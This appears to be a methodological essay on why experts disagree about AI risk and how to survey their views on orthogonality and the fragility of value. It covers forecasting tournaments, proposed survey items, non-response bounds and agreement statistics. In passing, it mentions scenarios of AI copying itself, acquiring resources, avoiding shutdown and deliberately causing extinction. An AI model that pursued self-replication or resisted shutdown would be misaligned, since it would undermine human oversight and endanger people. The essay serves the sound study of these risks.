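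A correlation between familiarity and concern doesn't show which causes which. Reading the arguments may worry people, but people who are already worried also read more. Researchers who find the first article unconvincing may never read a second, so their scepticism keeps them unfamiliar with the arguments. Something else could cause both, such as having friends in effective altruism or enjoying abstract arguments. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign the reading at random or follow the same people for years. Field did assign it at random, but with too few people to detect a modest effect.

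There is some evidence of selection among the experts in the 2022 tournament. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage that readers quoted under the institute's announcement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

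Personality could also contribute to the difference. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's summary of the later project, notes that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but the institute did not measure either group's personality.

Alignment researchers keep changing their minds after they join the field, so selection does not explain everything. The 69% who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" had not simply grown more confident in the field's best-known story. However, selection would itself produce some decline, because if people join when they find a scenario most convincing, many will later find it less so.

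Professional incentives could strengthen opinions on both sides. Researchers at AI companies may lose money and standing if governments restrict their work, which gives them a reason to doubt that it is dangerous. Alignment researchers' jobs and grants depend on funders believing that the problem is serious. Bensinger also warned that his respondents may have been influenced by knowing his views and his employer. None of these surveys measured how much incentives matter, and a financial interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false.

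### Different expectations about when very capable AI will come

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 has more reason to worry today than someone who expects it in 2400, even if they agree about everything else. Timelines can therefore explain why two people who accept both the orthogonality thesis and the fragility of value differ in how much they worry. But neither claim depends on when superintelligence arrives, so timelines are not a reason to reject either one.

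Different timelines don't seem to explain most of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, participants supposed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

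Even these increases may partly reflect a change in the question. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts had given medians of exactly 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100 from all causes. Some participants may therefore have repeated their overall forecasts instead of estimating how much AI arriving earlier would raise the risk.

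The 2023 collaboration provides better evidence that differing timelines help explain the disagreement, though not timelines for when AI will overtake people at most mental work. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in deploying new systems.

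The groups came closer to agreement when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and counted the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being as disasters, along with extinction.

| Period | Concerned: chance of such a disaster | Sceptics: chance of such a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
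| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are group medians, so the periods do not add up exactly to the total.)

Timing therefore explains much of the disagreement about whether AI will ever do great harm. It explains less of the disagreement about AI's goals, because the list of disasters includes deliberate misuse by people. The two groups' median probabilities that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%.

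By 2025 AI had progressed faster than either group in the tournament expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and domain experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did. This is some evidence for the experts' timelines. But across all questions with known answers, participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with how much long-term risk they saw.

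### Reasoning from present systems and reasoning about limits

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasted two ways of thinking about AI risk. People who take an engineering approach extrapolate from trends in how existing systems behave. Those who take a philosophical approach consider what very advanced systems would be like in the limit, and they take thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser seriously. Steinhardt thought that machine learning researchers undervalued the philosophical approach.

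Bostrom's case for orthogonality is philosophical, since nobody can yet test every combination of goals and intelligence. An engineer might accept its logic and still think it doesn't help predict what companies will build.

The 2023 collaboration found a similar divide. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, because they thought that each step could fail and that the world rarely fits a theory neatly. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight. Participants also considered a scenario in which, by 2030, experts chosen by the concerned team agreed that there was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. In that case, the median concerned participant would cut their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

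Practical demonstrations mattered more to the sceptics. If evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics gave such a finding a 1% chance of happening by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 25%. The sceptics' answers are from 2023 and may be out of date, because the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face has happened since.

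The disagreement doesn't really divide engineers from philosophers, though. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. Russell and Bengio are computer scientists, while Müller and Cannon, who reject the usual argument for AI risk, reason about limits. The concerned group also argued from history, noting that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Habits of reasoning probably contribute to the disagreement, but neither study measured them among working engineers.

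Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the participants' disagreement was about how likely a capable AI is to develop dangerous goals. Sceptics tended to agree that such goals are possible, so they seem to accept something like the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. But they saw no compelling reason to think dangerous goals much more likely than others.

Some sceptics found the variety of possible goals reassuring. They argued that few goals call for killing everyone, and that a machine indifferent to people might spend its time on pure mathematics. Concerned participants cited instrumental convergence, replying that a machine doing mathematics could try to acquire the energy and materials that people need to live. Another sceptic expected AI systems to learn human values from human data, which would make the range of possible goals less relevant to the systems people train.

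The study provides much less evidence about fragility. One concerned participant described preserving human civilisation and its autonomy as a "very narrow and delicate target". But the main forecasts were about extinction and the collapse of population or the economy, so participants did not have to judge how much value a future without human values would contain.

### Different readings of the same words

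People can also seem to disagree because they use the same word to mean different things. In 2011, Chalmers, who helped run the PhilPapers surveys, suggested testing for this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything.

Bostrom and Mitchell could test whether they disagree only about the word "intelligent" by discussing, without using it, whether a machine could outplan every human government and company while caring only about paperclips. If Mitchell said yes but would not call the machine intelligent, the dispute would be verbal. But Mitchell's argument is partly a prediction about what such a machine could do, so at least part of the dispute is about more than the word.

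Even specialists read the same question differently in Bensinger's survey. One respondent gave a 50% chance of great loss from AI systems not doing what people intended, but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. Another asked whether "wanted" in the question meant people's present values or their values after reflection, the same ambiguity that divided Barnett and Yudkowsky.

A third respondent noticed an ambiguity that directly affects answers about fragility. A future worth "drastically less than it could have been" could mean a ruined world or one that is wonderful by present standards but far short of the best possible. The respondent tried to answer somewhere between these two readings. Because of the ambiguity, two people could expect the same future and still give very different answers.

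The answer format can matter even more. According to readers' comments under the institute's announcement, people in a public survey linked to the 2022 tournament gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee confirmed that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts.

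Wording explains little of the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 collaboration, because participants had a numerical definition of catastrophe and weeks to clear up misunderstandings. They also forecast a different event, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Respondents are more likely to misread questions in short surveys, where they often have neither a numerical definition nor time to clear up misunderstandings.

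## Writing the questions and choosing the respondents

A busy researcher may spend only 15 minutes on an online survey, so each question has to make clear at once which version of the orthogonality thesis or the fragility of value it covers.

### Ten separate propositions

Answers to a question that combines several claims are hard to interpret. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report asking machine learning researchers in 2019 how important it was for companies and governments to manage the challenge of value alignment. They defined value alignment as AI systems being "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". An engineer worried about unreliable software and a philosopher worried about paperclip maximisers could both have called it very important.

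A better survey would split each claim into propositions that people can accept or reject separately. The ten items proposed below are new and untested. Respondents would first read two definitions. A highly intelligent AI is better than the best human experts at predicting events, making plans and finding ways to achieve almost any goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

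| | Claim | Proposed wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Orthogonality, possible minds | A highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, including a pointless or cruel one. |
| 2 | Orthogonality, minds people could build | Given enough time and money, people could build a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips. |
| 3 | Strong orthogonality | An AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other AI with the same computing power. |
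| 4 | Independence in trained systems | Among AI systems that companies train in the next 20 years, will the more intelligent ones be more or less likely to have goals that are good for people? |
| 5 | Convergence claim | All highly intelligent AIs would end up with the same final goals, whatever their makers wanted. |
| 6 | Complexity of value | No description short enough to fit on one page could capture everything people care about. |
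| 7 | Fragility, a single omission | A powerful AI shapes the whole future according to human values, except that it sees nothing wrong with endless repetition. How much of the future's possible value would be lost? |
| 8 | Fragility, detailed inheritance | A future shaped by powerful AI would contain almost nothing of value unless the AI's goals matched human values in detail. |
| 9 | Narrow target | Most futures that people today would call wonderful would achieve less than half the value of the best possible future. |
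| 10 | What training will produce | The first highly intelligent AIs will pursue what people value for its own sake. |

Item 3 includes a percentage because Yudkowsky and Christiano meant different standards of efficiency when they argued about strong orthogonality. Item 4 is a question rather than a statement that goals and intelligence will be unrelated, because people would reject that statement for opposite reasons. Some expect more intelligent systems to be kinder, and others expect them to be more dangerous.

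Item 7 covers only one omission, and people may think others are worse. A surveyor could randomly split the sample into thirds and give each third a different version, in which the AI ignores repetition, does not care whether discoveries and friendships are real, or places no value on consciousness. If most people thought only the loss of consciousness was disastrous, they would accept a much narrower claim than Yudkowsky's.

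For items 7 to 9, the instructions would tell respondents to judge by the values they hold now. Anti-realists could then answer without assuming that moral facts exist. The instruction would also remove the ambiguity between people's present values and the values they would have after reflection, which one of Bensinger's respondents noticed.

Items 1 and 5 are nearly opposites, so anyone who rates both as very likely has probably misread one of them. The share of respondents who do this roughly indicates how common careless answers are on the other items.

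### The answer options

Item 4 needs options ranging from "much more likely" to "much less likely", and item 7 needs percentages of value lost. For each of the other eight items, respondents would choose one of five bands for the probability that the statement is true: 0–20%, 21–40%, 41–60%, 61–80% or 81–100%. AI Impacts already uses these bands for its question about an intelligence explosion.

Importance needs a separate question. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the lowest option for Russell's argument, "not a real problem", denies that the problem exists, while the other four options are about how important it is. A researcher who finds the argument sound but trivial cannot report both opinions. After items 1 and 8, respondents could therefore also rate how much the statement, if true, should affect how people develop AI. Cooper, for example, might rate item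 1 as likely to be true but of almost no practical importance.

Likelihood bands also avoid some problems with agreement scales. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) point out that someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, or may always be happy and find "generally" too weak. "Strongly disagree" can express either an extreme opinion or great confidence in a moderate one. In experiments across many European countries, they found that agreement scales produced much less reliable and valid answers than options written for each question, such as "never" to "always".

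Other researchers are less convinced. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that tailored options improve data quality. Tailored options can also introduce bias. In the experiment reported in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions* (Wessman, 2023), they produced more positive answers than agreement scales, the opposite of what Wessman expected. One possible reason is that tailored options can be unbalanced. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes a scale with the options "completely", "mostly", "somewhat", "a little bit" and "not at all". Four of the five are positive, which leaves only one for people with negative opinions. Five bands of equal width avoid this problem.

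### People with no opinion

Many people who choose the middle of an agreement scale have no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) reports a 2008 survey in which interviewers asked 3,113 people in Britain about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Anyone who chose "neither/nor" then had to explain why. Only 16%, 13% and 25% of them, depending on the topic, said they had an opinion in the middle, while most said they didn't really have an opinion.

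The follow-up question worked, but adding a "don't know" option did not. When the researchers offered that option to a random half of a new sample, just as many people chose "neither/nor" as before.

People who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely than others to choose a middle answer when they meant "don't know", perhaps because they felt they ought to have a view. AI researchers may feel the same about the goals of AI systems. But they would be answering privately online, with no interviewer to impress, and most people rarely think about any of the three British topics.

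The proposed survey would therefore label the middle band "about as likely to be true as false", offer "I have no view" as a separate option, and ask everyone who chose the middle band which of the two they meant. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* notes that survey researchers still disagree about whether to offer these options. But a survey about claims many respondents have never considered would be misleading without a "no view" option.

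The share of "don't know" answers also indicates how confident the other respondents are. Across 161 survey questions, *We Don't Know Means They're Not Sure* (2021) found that this share explained about half of the variation in their confidence. If 40% of researchers had no view on item 3, the other 60% would probably hold their opinions tentatively.

### Making sure people understand the questions

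None of the ten items includes the words "orthogonality" or "fragility", because many people misread such terms or don't know them. Complicated wording may also push people towards neutral answers. *What Are They Answering?*, a short note, reports that more complicated questions drew more neutral answers in one workplace questionnaire, which is weak evidence. No experiment appears to have compared naming a thesis with describing it, so a surveyor could add the name for a random quarter of respondents and see whether their answers differ.

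Questions are also better without people's names. AI Impacts attributed the risk argument in its survey to Stuart Russell, and some respondents' ratings may have reflected their opinion of him.

A comprehension check would catch people who reject item 1 because they take "intelligent" to mean "wise". After reading the definitions, respondents could say whether an AI that plans better than any human expert but cares only about counting grains of sand is highly intelligent as defined. The correct answer is yes. Mitchell could answer yes and still think the definition is bad, because the check is only about what the definition implies.

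Such checks do not catch everyone. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traces one puzzling result in an earlier study of conspiracy theories to inattentive and fraudulent answers, and concludes that attention checks alone did not fully fix the problem. Individually invited researchers are less likely to be frauds than members of a cheap online panel, but they may still skim. The surveyor should publish results both with and without the respondents who fail the checks, because excluding them could limit the sample to researchers who already know the debate.

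### Reversed wordings

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the earlier study, Hill and Roberts gave randomly assigned groups opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions and found that this tendency inflated estimates of belief in conspiracy theories. A likelihood scale may reduce the tendency, but people could still give higher probabilities to whatever statement they are shown.

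Suppose that half of the sample rates item 2 and the other half rates its opposite: "However much time and money they had, people could not build a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips." The first group gives the original an average probability of 70%. The second gives the opposite 50%, which implies 50% for the original. If the habit of agreeing raises both ratings equally, the true average for the original is halfway between 70% and 50%, or 60%. Showing everyone the original would then have overstated acceptance by 10 points.

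This works only if the two versions are exact opposites. Saris and colleagues give the example of one statement that doctors "usually" discuss treatments with their patients and another that they "rarely" do. Someone who thinks doctors do so half the time can reject both statements without being biased. Items 2, 3, 5 and 6 have exact opposites. Item 1 is harder to reverse because "almost any" allows for a few exceptions, and people may disagree about how many.

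Before launching the survey, the surveyor should watch people from each group think aloud as they answer it. AI Impacts tested its questions this way. The method can show when a respondent misreads the words, misjudges what the question is about, or has a clear opinion that no option fits. A philosopher might object that "end up" in item 5 could mean after a year or after a million years, and an engineer might ask how anyone would measure efficiency in item 3.

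Think-aloud testing will not reveal every problem. AI Impacts still found a gap of decades between answers to its questions about tasks and answers to its questions about occupations, though neither version probably looked odd to respondents who saw only that one. To detect that kind of effect, a survey needs to assign different wordings to respondents at random.

### Whose answers to collect

Nobody is an expert on all ten items. Items 1 and 5 depend partly on how reasons and motivation work, which meta-ethicists study. Machine learning researchers know more about what training produces, which matters for items 4 and 10. Items 7 to 9 concern what is valuable. Whether anyone has special authority on that is debatable, though philosophers may be better at noticing what an imagined future leaves out.

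Conference authors are the easiest group to sample because conferences publish their names, but sampling only them misses many people who build AI products and don't publish. Of the 3,030 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted, 524 (17%) responded. Respondents had published less influential work than those who did not respond and were more likely to work at universities. About 91% were men, similar to the field as a whole. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future surveys also include AI ethics experts and social scientists.

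Meta-ethicists are a much smaller group, and many have probably never thought about the goals of machines. A surveyor could find them through their publications or the specialisms they list on PhilPapers. They would be most useful for testing the link between moral realism, internalism and orthogonality, since they could answer the PhilPapers questions and the ten items in the same survey. Their answers would replace the forum post's assumptions with data.

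Alignment researchers have thought about these claims the most, but many chose their job because they found the claims convincing. Surveying only them would probably overstate how widely experts accept the claims. Excluding them would also be a mistake, since people often specialise in a subject because they have good reasons to think it matters.

Results for a pooled sample would depend heavily on how many people came from each group. Suppose 50% of 20,000 conference authors accept item 1, along with 60% of 500 meta-ethicists and 90% of 500 alignment researchers. Across all 21,000 people, acceptance is 51%. If each group counts equally, it is 67%. A surveyor could use the same answers to report either figure as "the view of experts".

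A survey would do better to give all three groups the same items and publish their answers separately. The groups overlap, so it should also ask respondents what their main work is. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of conference authors, 15% said they were very familiar with AI safety, which the survey described as having worked on the topic. It would also help to include AI Impacts' question about how much respondents have already thought about a topic. Its five options range from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "This has been a particular interest of mine".

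### How many answers are enough

The usual margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people agree, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is largest when *p* is 0.5. A margin of 0.05 then requires *n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 people. The margin for the difference between two groups of 385 is about 7 percentage points, so a survey of this size could not reliably detect a small disagreement between them.

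Small groups need fewer answers, because each answer covers a larger share of the group. For a group of *N* people, the number needed falls to about 385 / (1 + 384/*N*). If there are 500 meta-ethicists, 218 answers are enough. But that requires a 44% response rate, close to the 47% that Bourget and Chalmers achieved in 2009 and far above their 23% in 2020. Even if the surveyor invited everyone, a 23% response rate would give 115 answers and a margin of about 8 points.

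At a 15% response rate, a survey would have to invite about 2,570 conference authors to get 385 answers. The margin of error would then be 5 percentage points, but only if the people who answer are like a random sample of everyone invited.

### What the other 85% might think

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 54% of those who answered rated Russell's problem at least very important. Since 15% of the people invited responded, the share of all invitees who hold that view could be from 8% (0.15 × 0.54) to 93% (that 8% plus the 85% who did not respond).

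Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed how to calculate such limits even when nothing is known about the missing answers. Anything more precise usually requires assumptions that researchers cannot test with the survey data.

A larger sample does not help. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a margin that includes non-response. For a response rate *r* and *n* answers, it is

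½ × √(*r*² / *n* + (1 − *r*)²).

With *r* = 0.15 and *n* = 385, the result is 42.5 percentage points. A hundred times as many answers would still give 42.5, because only the first term shrinks. This figure measures typical error in the worst case, so it is not directly comparable with a 95% margin. Dominitz and Manski apply the formula to a *New York Times* election poll with a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional estimate for Donald Trump was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points, while theirs is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

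Pollsters often try to correct for non-response by weighting. If few industry researchers answer, for instance, pollsters give more weight to the answers they do get from that group. Dominitz and Manski point out that this works only if the industry researchers who answered think like those who did not. If we know nothing about what the missing people think, weighting doesn't narrow the range of possible results for the whole population.

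An extreme range like 8% to 93% is too wide for most purposes, because it allows for all 17,000 researchers who did not reply having the same opinion. A surveyor can narrow it by stating an assumption that readers can accept or reject. The table applies several such assumptions to the same survey and includes three hypothetical follow-ups, in which the surveyor contacts a random sample of the people who did not reply. All figures ignore sampling error.

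| What the surveyor knows or assumes about those who did not reply | Possible share of everyone invited who agree |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8–93% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them agree | 34–68% |
| Their agreement is within 20 points of the respondents' | 37–71% |
| They agree less often than respondents, by at most 10 points | 46–54% |
| Half of a follow-up sample replies, and 44% of those agree | 27–69% |
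| The same, and agreement among the rest is within 20 points of 44% | 37–54% |
| 91% of a follow-up sample replies, and 44% of those agree | 42–50% |

A surveyor who thinks that worried researchers are keener to take part could assume that people who did not reply agree less often. Evidence from AI Impacts suggests that this effect is limited. Only 10.3% of its respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Suppose that all of them were among the 54%, that none of the people who did not reply had such an interest, and that those people would have answered like the remaining respondents. The share for everyone invited would then be about 50%, only four points lower.

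But people can also decline a survey because they are sceptical. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Two of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected that long-term risks were getting attention at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands prove very little, but their answers show that scepticism as well as enthusiasm may affect who responds.

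### Going back to the people who did not reply

A follow-up survey of people who did not reply replaces some of these assumptions with evidence. Smith (2009), *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a study of American nurses in which 27% of those invited in California and 39% in Pennsylvania replied. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 nurses who had not replied, offered them money and sent them a much shorter questionnaire, which 91% answered.

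To combine the two rounds, the surveyor weights each by the share of invited people it represents. If 54% of the original respondents agree and 44% of the follow-up sample does, the estimate for everyone invited is 0.15 × 54% + 0.85 × 44%, or about 45.5%. The follow-up counts for far more than the original, even if only 182 people answered it, because it represents 85% of those invited.

Sampling error in the follow-up therefore matters a great deal. If the surveyor contacts 200 people and 182 reply, the range of 42% to 50% in the table widens to about 36% to 56%. This is much less precise than the original survey's apparent margin of 5 points, but it requires far weaker assumptions.

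In Smith's study, the nurses who had not replied at first differed demographically from the original respondents but sometimes had the same opinions. In California, 6% of the original respondents were men, compared with 10.6% of the follow-up sample, yet both groups gave their hospitals the same average rating. On that question, the follow-up only added random error, which made the combined estimate less than a quarter as accurate as the original one. But nobody could have known that the ratings would match without doing the follow-up. The result also shows that comparing the two groups' careers and demographics, as AI Impacts did, is a poor way to find out whether their opinions differ.

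Busy AI researchers may not respond at a rate as high as 91%. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* warns that follow-ups have non-respondents too, since some people can't be reached and others refuse again. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* deals with this in randomised experiments by using a follow-up to reduce the number of people whose outcomes are unknown, then calculating the worst case for the rest. The table row for a 50% reply rate in the follow-up sample uses the same reasoning.

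A follow-up for conference authors could consist of the two definitions and items 1 and 8, and would take a couple of minutes. The cost would be modest. AI Impacts budgeted about $100,000 for payments to respondents, and Grace has suggested paying some people much more to measure non-response bias. Offering $200 each to 200 people who had not replied would cost at most $40,000.

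## Calculating how much experts agree

An average rating can't show how far experts agree. Suppose two groups of 100 people rate item 1, that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, on the five likelihood bands, numbered from 1 (0–20%) to 5 (81–100%). In the first group, 80 people choose band 3, ten choose band 2 and ten choose band 4. In the second, 40 choose band 1, 40 choose band 5, ten choose band 2 and ten choose band 4. Both groups average 3, but the first mostly agrees that the question is open, while the second is split between people who think the claim is very likely and people who think it is very unlikely.

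### Scores for agreement

Tastle and Wierman (2007), in *Consensus and dissention*, developed a score that separates these two groups. Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, give the formula:

consensus = 1 + Σ *p*ᵢ × log₂(1 − |*X*ᵢ − *μ*| / *d*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*, *X*ᵢ is that option's number, *μ* is the average answer and *d* is the distance between the lowest and highest options, which is 4 on a five-point scale. The score is 1 if everyone chooses the same option and 0 if half the group chooses the lowest option and half chooses the highest.

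AI Impacts' 2023 question about Russell's argument is a good test case. If the answers are numbered from 1 ("not a real problem") to 5 ("among the most important problems in the field"), they average 3.48.

| Option | Share | Distance from 3.48 | Logarithm | Share × logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.48 | −1.396 | −0.070 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.48 | −0.667 | −0.060 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.184 | −0.059 |
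| 4 | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.201 | −0.082 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 1.52 | −0.690 | −0.090 |

The last column adds up to −0.361, so the consensus score is about 0.64. That is less impressive than it sounds, because people spread evenly over all five options would score 0.43. (The documentation for the statistics software Stan implies 0.5 for an even spread, but the true figure depends on the number of options. With three options it is 0.33.)

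The political scientist Cees van der Eijk's measure avoids this problem by giving an even spread a score of 0, however many options there are. Unanimity scores 1, and an equal split between the two ends scores −1. As Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, explains, the method cuts the answers into layers. At least five in every 100 respondents chose each answer about Russell's argument, so the bottom layer has five people from each option, 25 in all, and scores 0. The next has four people from each of options 2 to 5 and scores 0.25, because it is slightly narrower. The remaining layers cover three options, two options and one, and score 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The final score weights each layer by its size:

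(25 × 0 + 16 × 0.25 + 12 × 0.5 + 38 × 0.75 + 9 × 1) / 100 = 0.475

On this measure, the respondents were about halfway between an even spread and unanimity.

The simplest method is to report the percentage who agree. The table compares all three methods, using invented groups of 100 people in every row except the last.

| People choosing options 1 to 5 | Average | Chose 4 or 5 | Consensus score | Van der Eijk's measure |
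| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 10, 80, 10, 0 | 3 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 40, 10, 0, 10, 40 | 3 | 50% | 0.12 | −0.66 |
| 0, 25, 50, 25, 0 | 3 | 25% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 95 | 4.8 | 95% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 5, 9, 32, 41, 13 (Russell's argument) | 3.48 | 54% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

### When the scores mislead

The percentage of experts who agree depends on which answers count as agreement. For Russell's argument, it is 86% if every "yes" counts, 54% if only "very important" and above count, and 13% if only the top answer counts. The percentage also doesn't show how many of the other experts disagree. In the first row, only 10% agree, but almost nobody disagrees.

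The consensus score can make a small, firm minority look like a serious division. In the fourth row, 95 people chose the top option and five chose the bottom one, yet the group scores lower than the loose cluster in the third row. Van der Eijk's measure ranks the two groups in the opposite order, which seems more sensible for judging whether a field has mostly settled on one answer. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on every possible way for 100 people to answer a five-point question. Tastle and Wierman's consensus score ranked the results much as the variance does (a rank correlation of 0.92), so it shares the variance's sensitivity to a few distant answers.

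Both scores also fail to distinguish mild disagreement from opposition. If half a group is unsure about item 1 (band 3) and half is convinced it is true (band 5), nobody thinks the claim is false. If half instead think it is probably false (band 2) and half think it is probably true (band 4), the two halves hold opposing views. Van der Eijk's measure is 0.17 in both cases, and the consensus score is 0.58.

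*A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* (Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima, 2021) tries to fix this with an index fitted to 60 polarisation researchers' ratings of 15 distributions. The index counts only pairs of people on opposite sides of the neutral point and gives more weight to pairs further apart. It is 0 for the group divided between bands 3 and 5 and about 54 out of 100 for the group divided between bands 2 and 4.

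Their index suits the likelihood bands but not the question about Russell's argument, where option 3, "moderately important", counts as a "yes". A simpler and better measure for that question is the chance that two respondents picked at random would be on opposite sides. If 14% said no and 86% said yes, that chance is about 24% (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). In an evenly divided field, it would be 50%.

Aranda and colleagues' own measure counts the fewest steps people would have to move along the scale to reach agreement. For 100 typical respondents on Russell's argument, that is 78 steps, with everyone moving to "very important". It would be 120 if responses were spread evenly across the scale and 200 if half were at each end. A more elaborate version matched the polarisation researchers' rankings better than van der Eijk's measure did (0.89 against 0.67), though Aranda and colleagues chose its settings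 by searching for the best fit to those same rankings.

Tastle and Tastle propose a version of the consensus score that is less useful here because it measures how close a group is to "strongly agree". It therefore mixes how much people agree with the statement and how much they agree with each other. In their example, two student teams both score 54%, although one team's answers cluster around "agree" and "neutral" and the other's are scattered across the whole scale.

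Aeppli and Ruedin (2022), in *How to Measure Agreement, Consensus, and Polarization in Ordinal Data*, found that the choice of method can change the conclusion, and recommended using several measures along with a graph. For the ten items proposed earlier, it would be enough to publish the full distribution, the shares above and below the middle band, van der Eijk's measure, and the share with no view. The last is needed because, as *Opinion dynamics* (2025) points out, the meaning of consensus becomes unclear once people can be neutral or abstain. If 60% of researchers had no view on strong orthogonality and the other 40% all chose band 4, every score would show perfect agreement, even though it covered only a minority of the field.

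### Checking whether groups read an item alike

These scores are of little use for comparing engineers with philosophers if the two groups interpret the question differently. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) addresses a similar problem across 155 countries, where the same point on a left–right scale can mean different things. It estimates people's positions from their answers to a shared set of questions instead of a single scale.

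Item response models make this kind of estimate. They assume that each person has some overall leaning towards a claim, *θ*, and that each question has a threshold, *b*, at which people become as likely to agree as not. In a common version, the probability of agreeing is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates people with different leanings. Take item 2, that people could build a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and *b* is −1. Someone with an average leaning towards orthogonality (*θ* = 0) would then have an 82% chance of agreeing.

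Differential item functioning means that people with the same leaning answer an item differently because of the group they belong to. If the threshold for item 2 were 0.5 among meta-ethicists, a meta-ethicist with the same average leaning would have only a 32% chance of agreeing. The threshold might be higher for meta-ethicists because many of them think a system has a "final goal" only if it can reflect on and endorse that goal. A surveyor can check for this by matching engineers and meta-ethicists who gave similar answers to items 1, 3 and 5, then comparing their answers to item 2.

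A gap would not prove that anyone had misread the question, because the meta-ethicists might have a special reason to doubt that people could build such a machine. The surveyor would have to ask some of them. The test can also miss a misreading that affects every item. If philosophers took "intelligent" to mean "wise" throughout, they would simply look less inclined to accept orthogonality.

These tests also have practical limits. Only four of the ten items are mainly about orthogonality, which is very few for estimating anyone's leaning, and the fragility items can't help because they concern a different claim. The tests also usually need a few hundred people per group, but only about 115 meta-ethicists would reply at the response rate of the last PhilPapers survey.

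### Looking for camps

Latent class analysis infers groups from patterns of answers instead of starting with known groups. It assumes that respondents belong to a small number of hidden classes, then estimates the size of each class and how its members tend to answer.

For example, an analysis might find two classes of respondents. In the first, with 60% of respondents, 95% accept item 1 and 90% accept item 3, the claim that a paperclip maximiser could think about as efficiently as any other AI. In the second, with the other 40%, 90% accept item 1 but only 10% accept item 3. Overall, 93% accept item 1, which would suggest broad agreement even though one class accepts strong orthogonality and the other accepts only the weak form. Someone who accepts item 1 and rejects item 3 has about an 85% chance of belonging to the second class, because 32.4% of all respondents would give those answers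 and be in the second class, while 5.7% would give them and be in the first.

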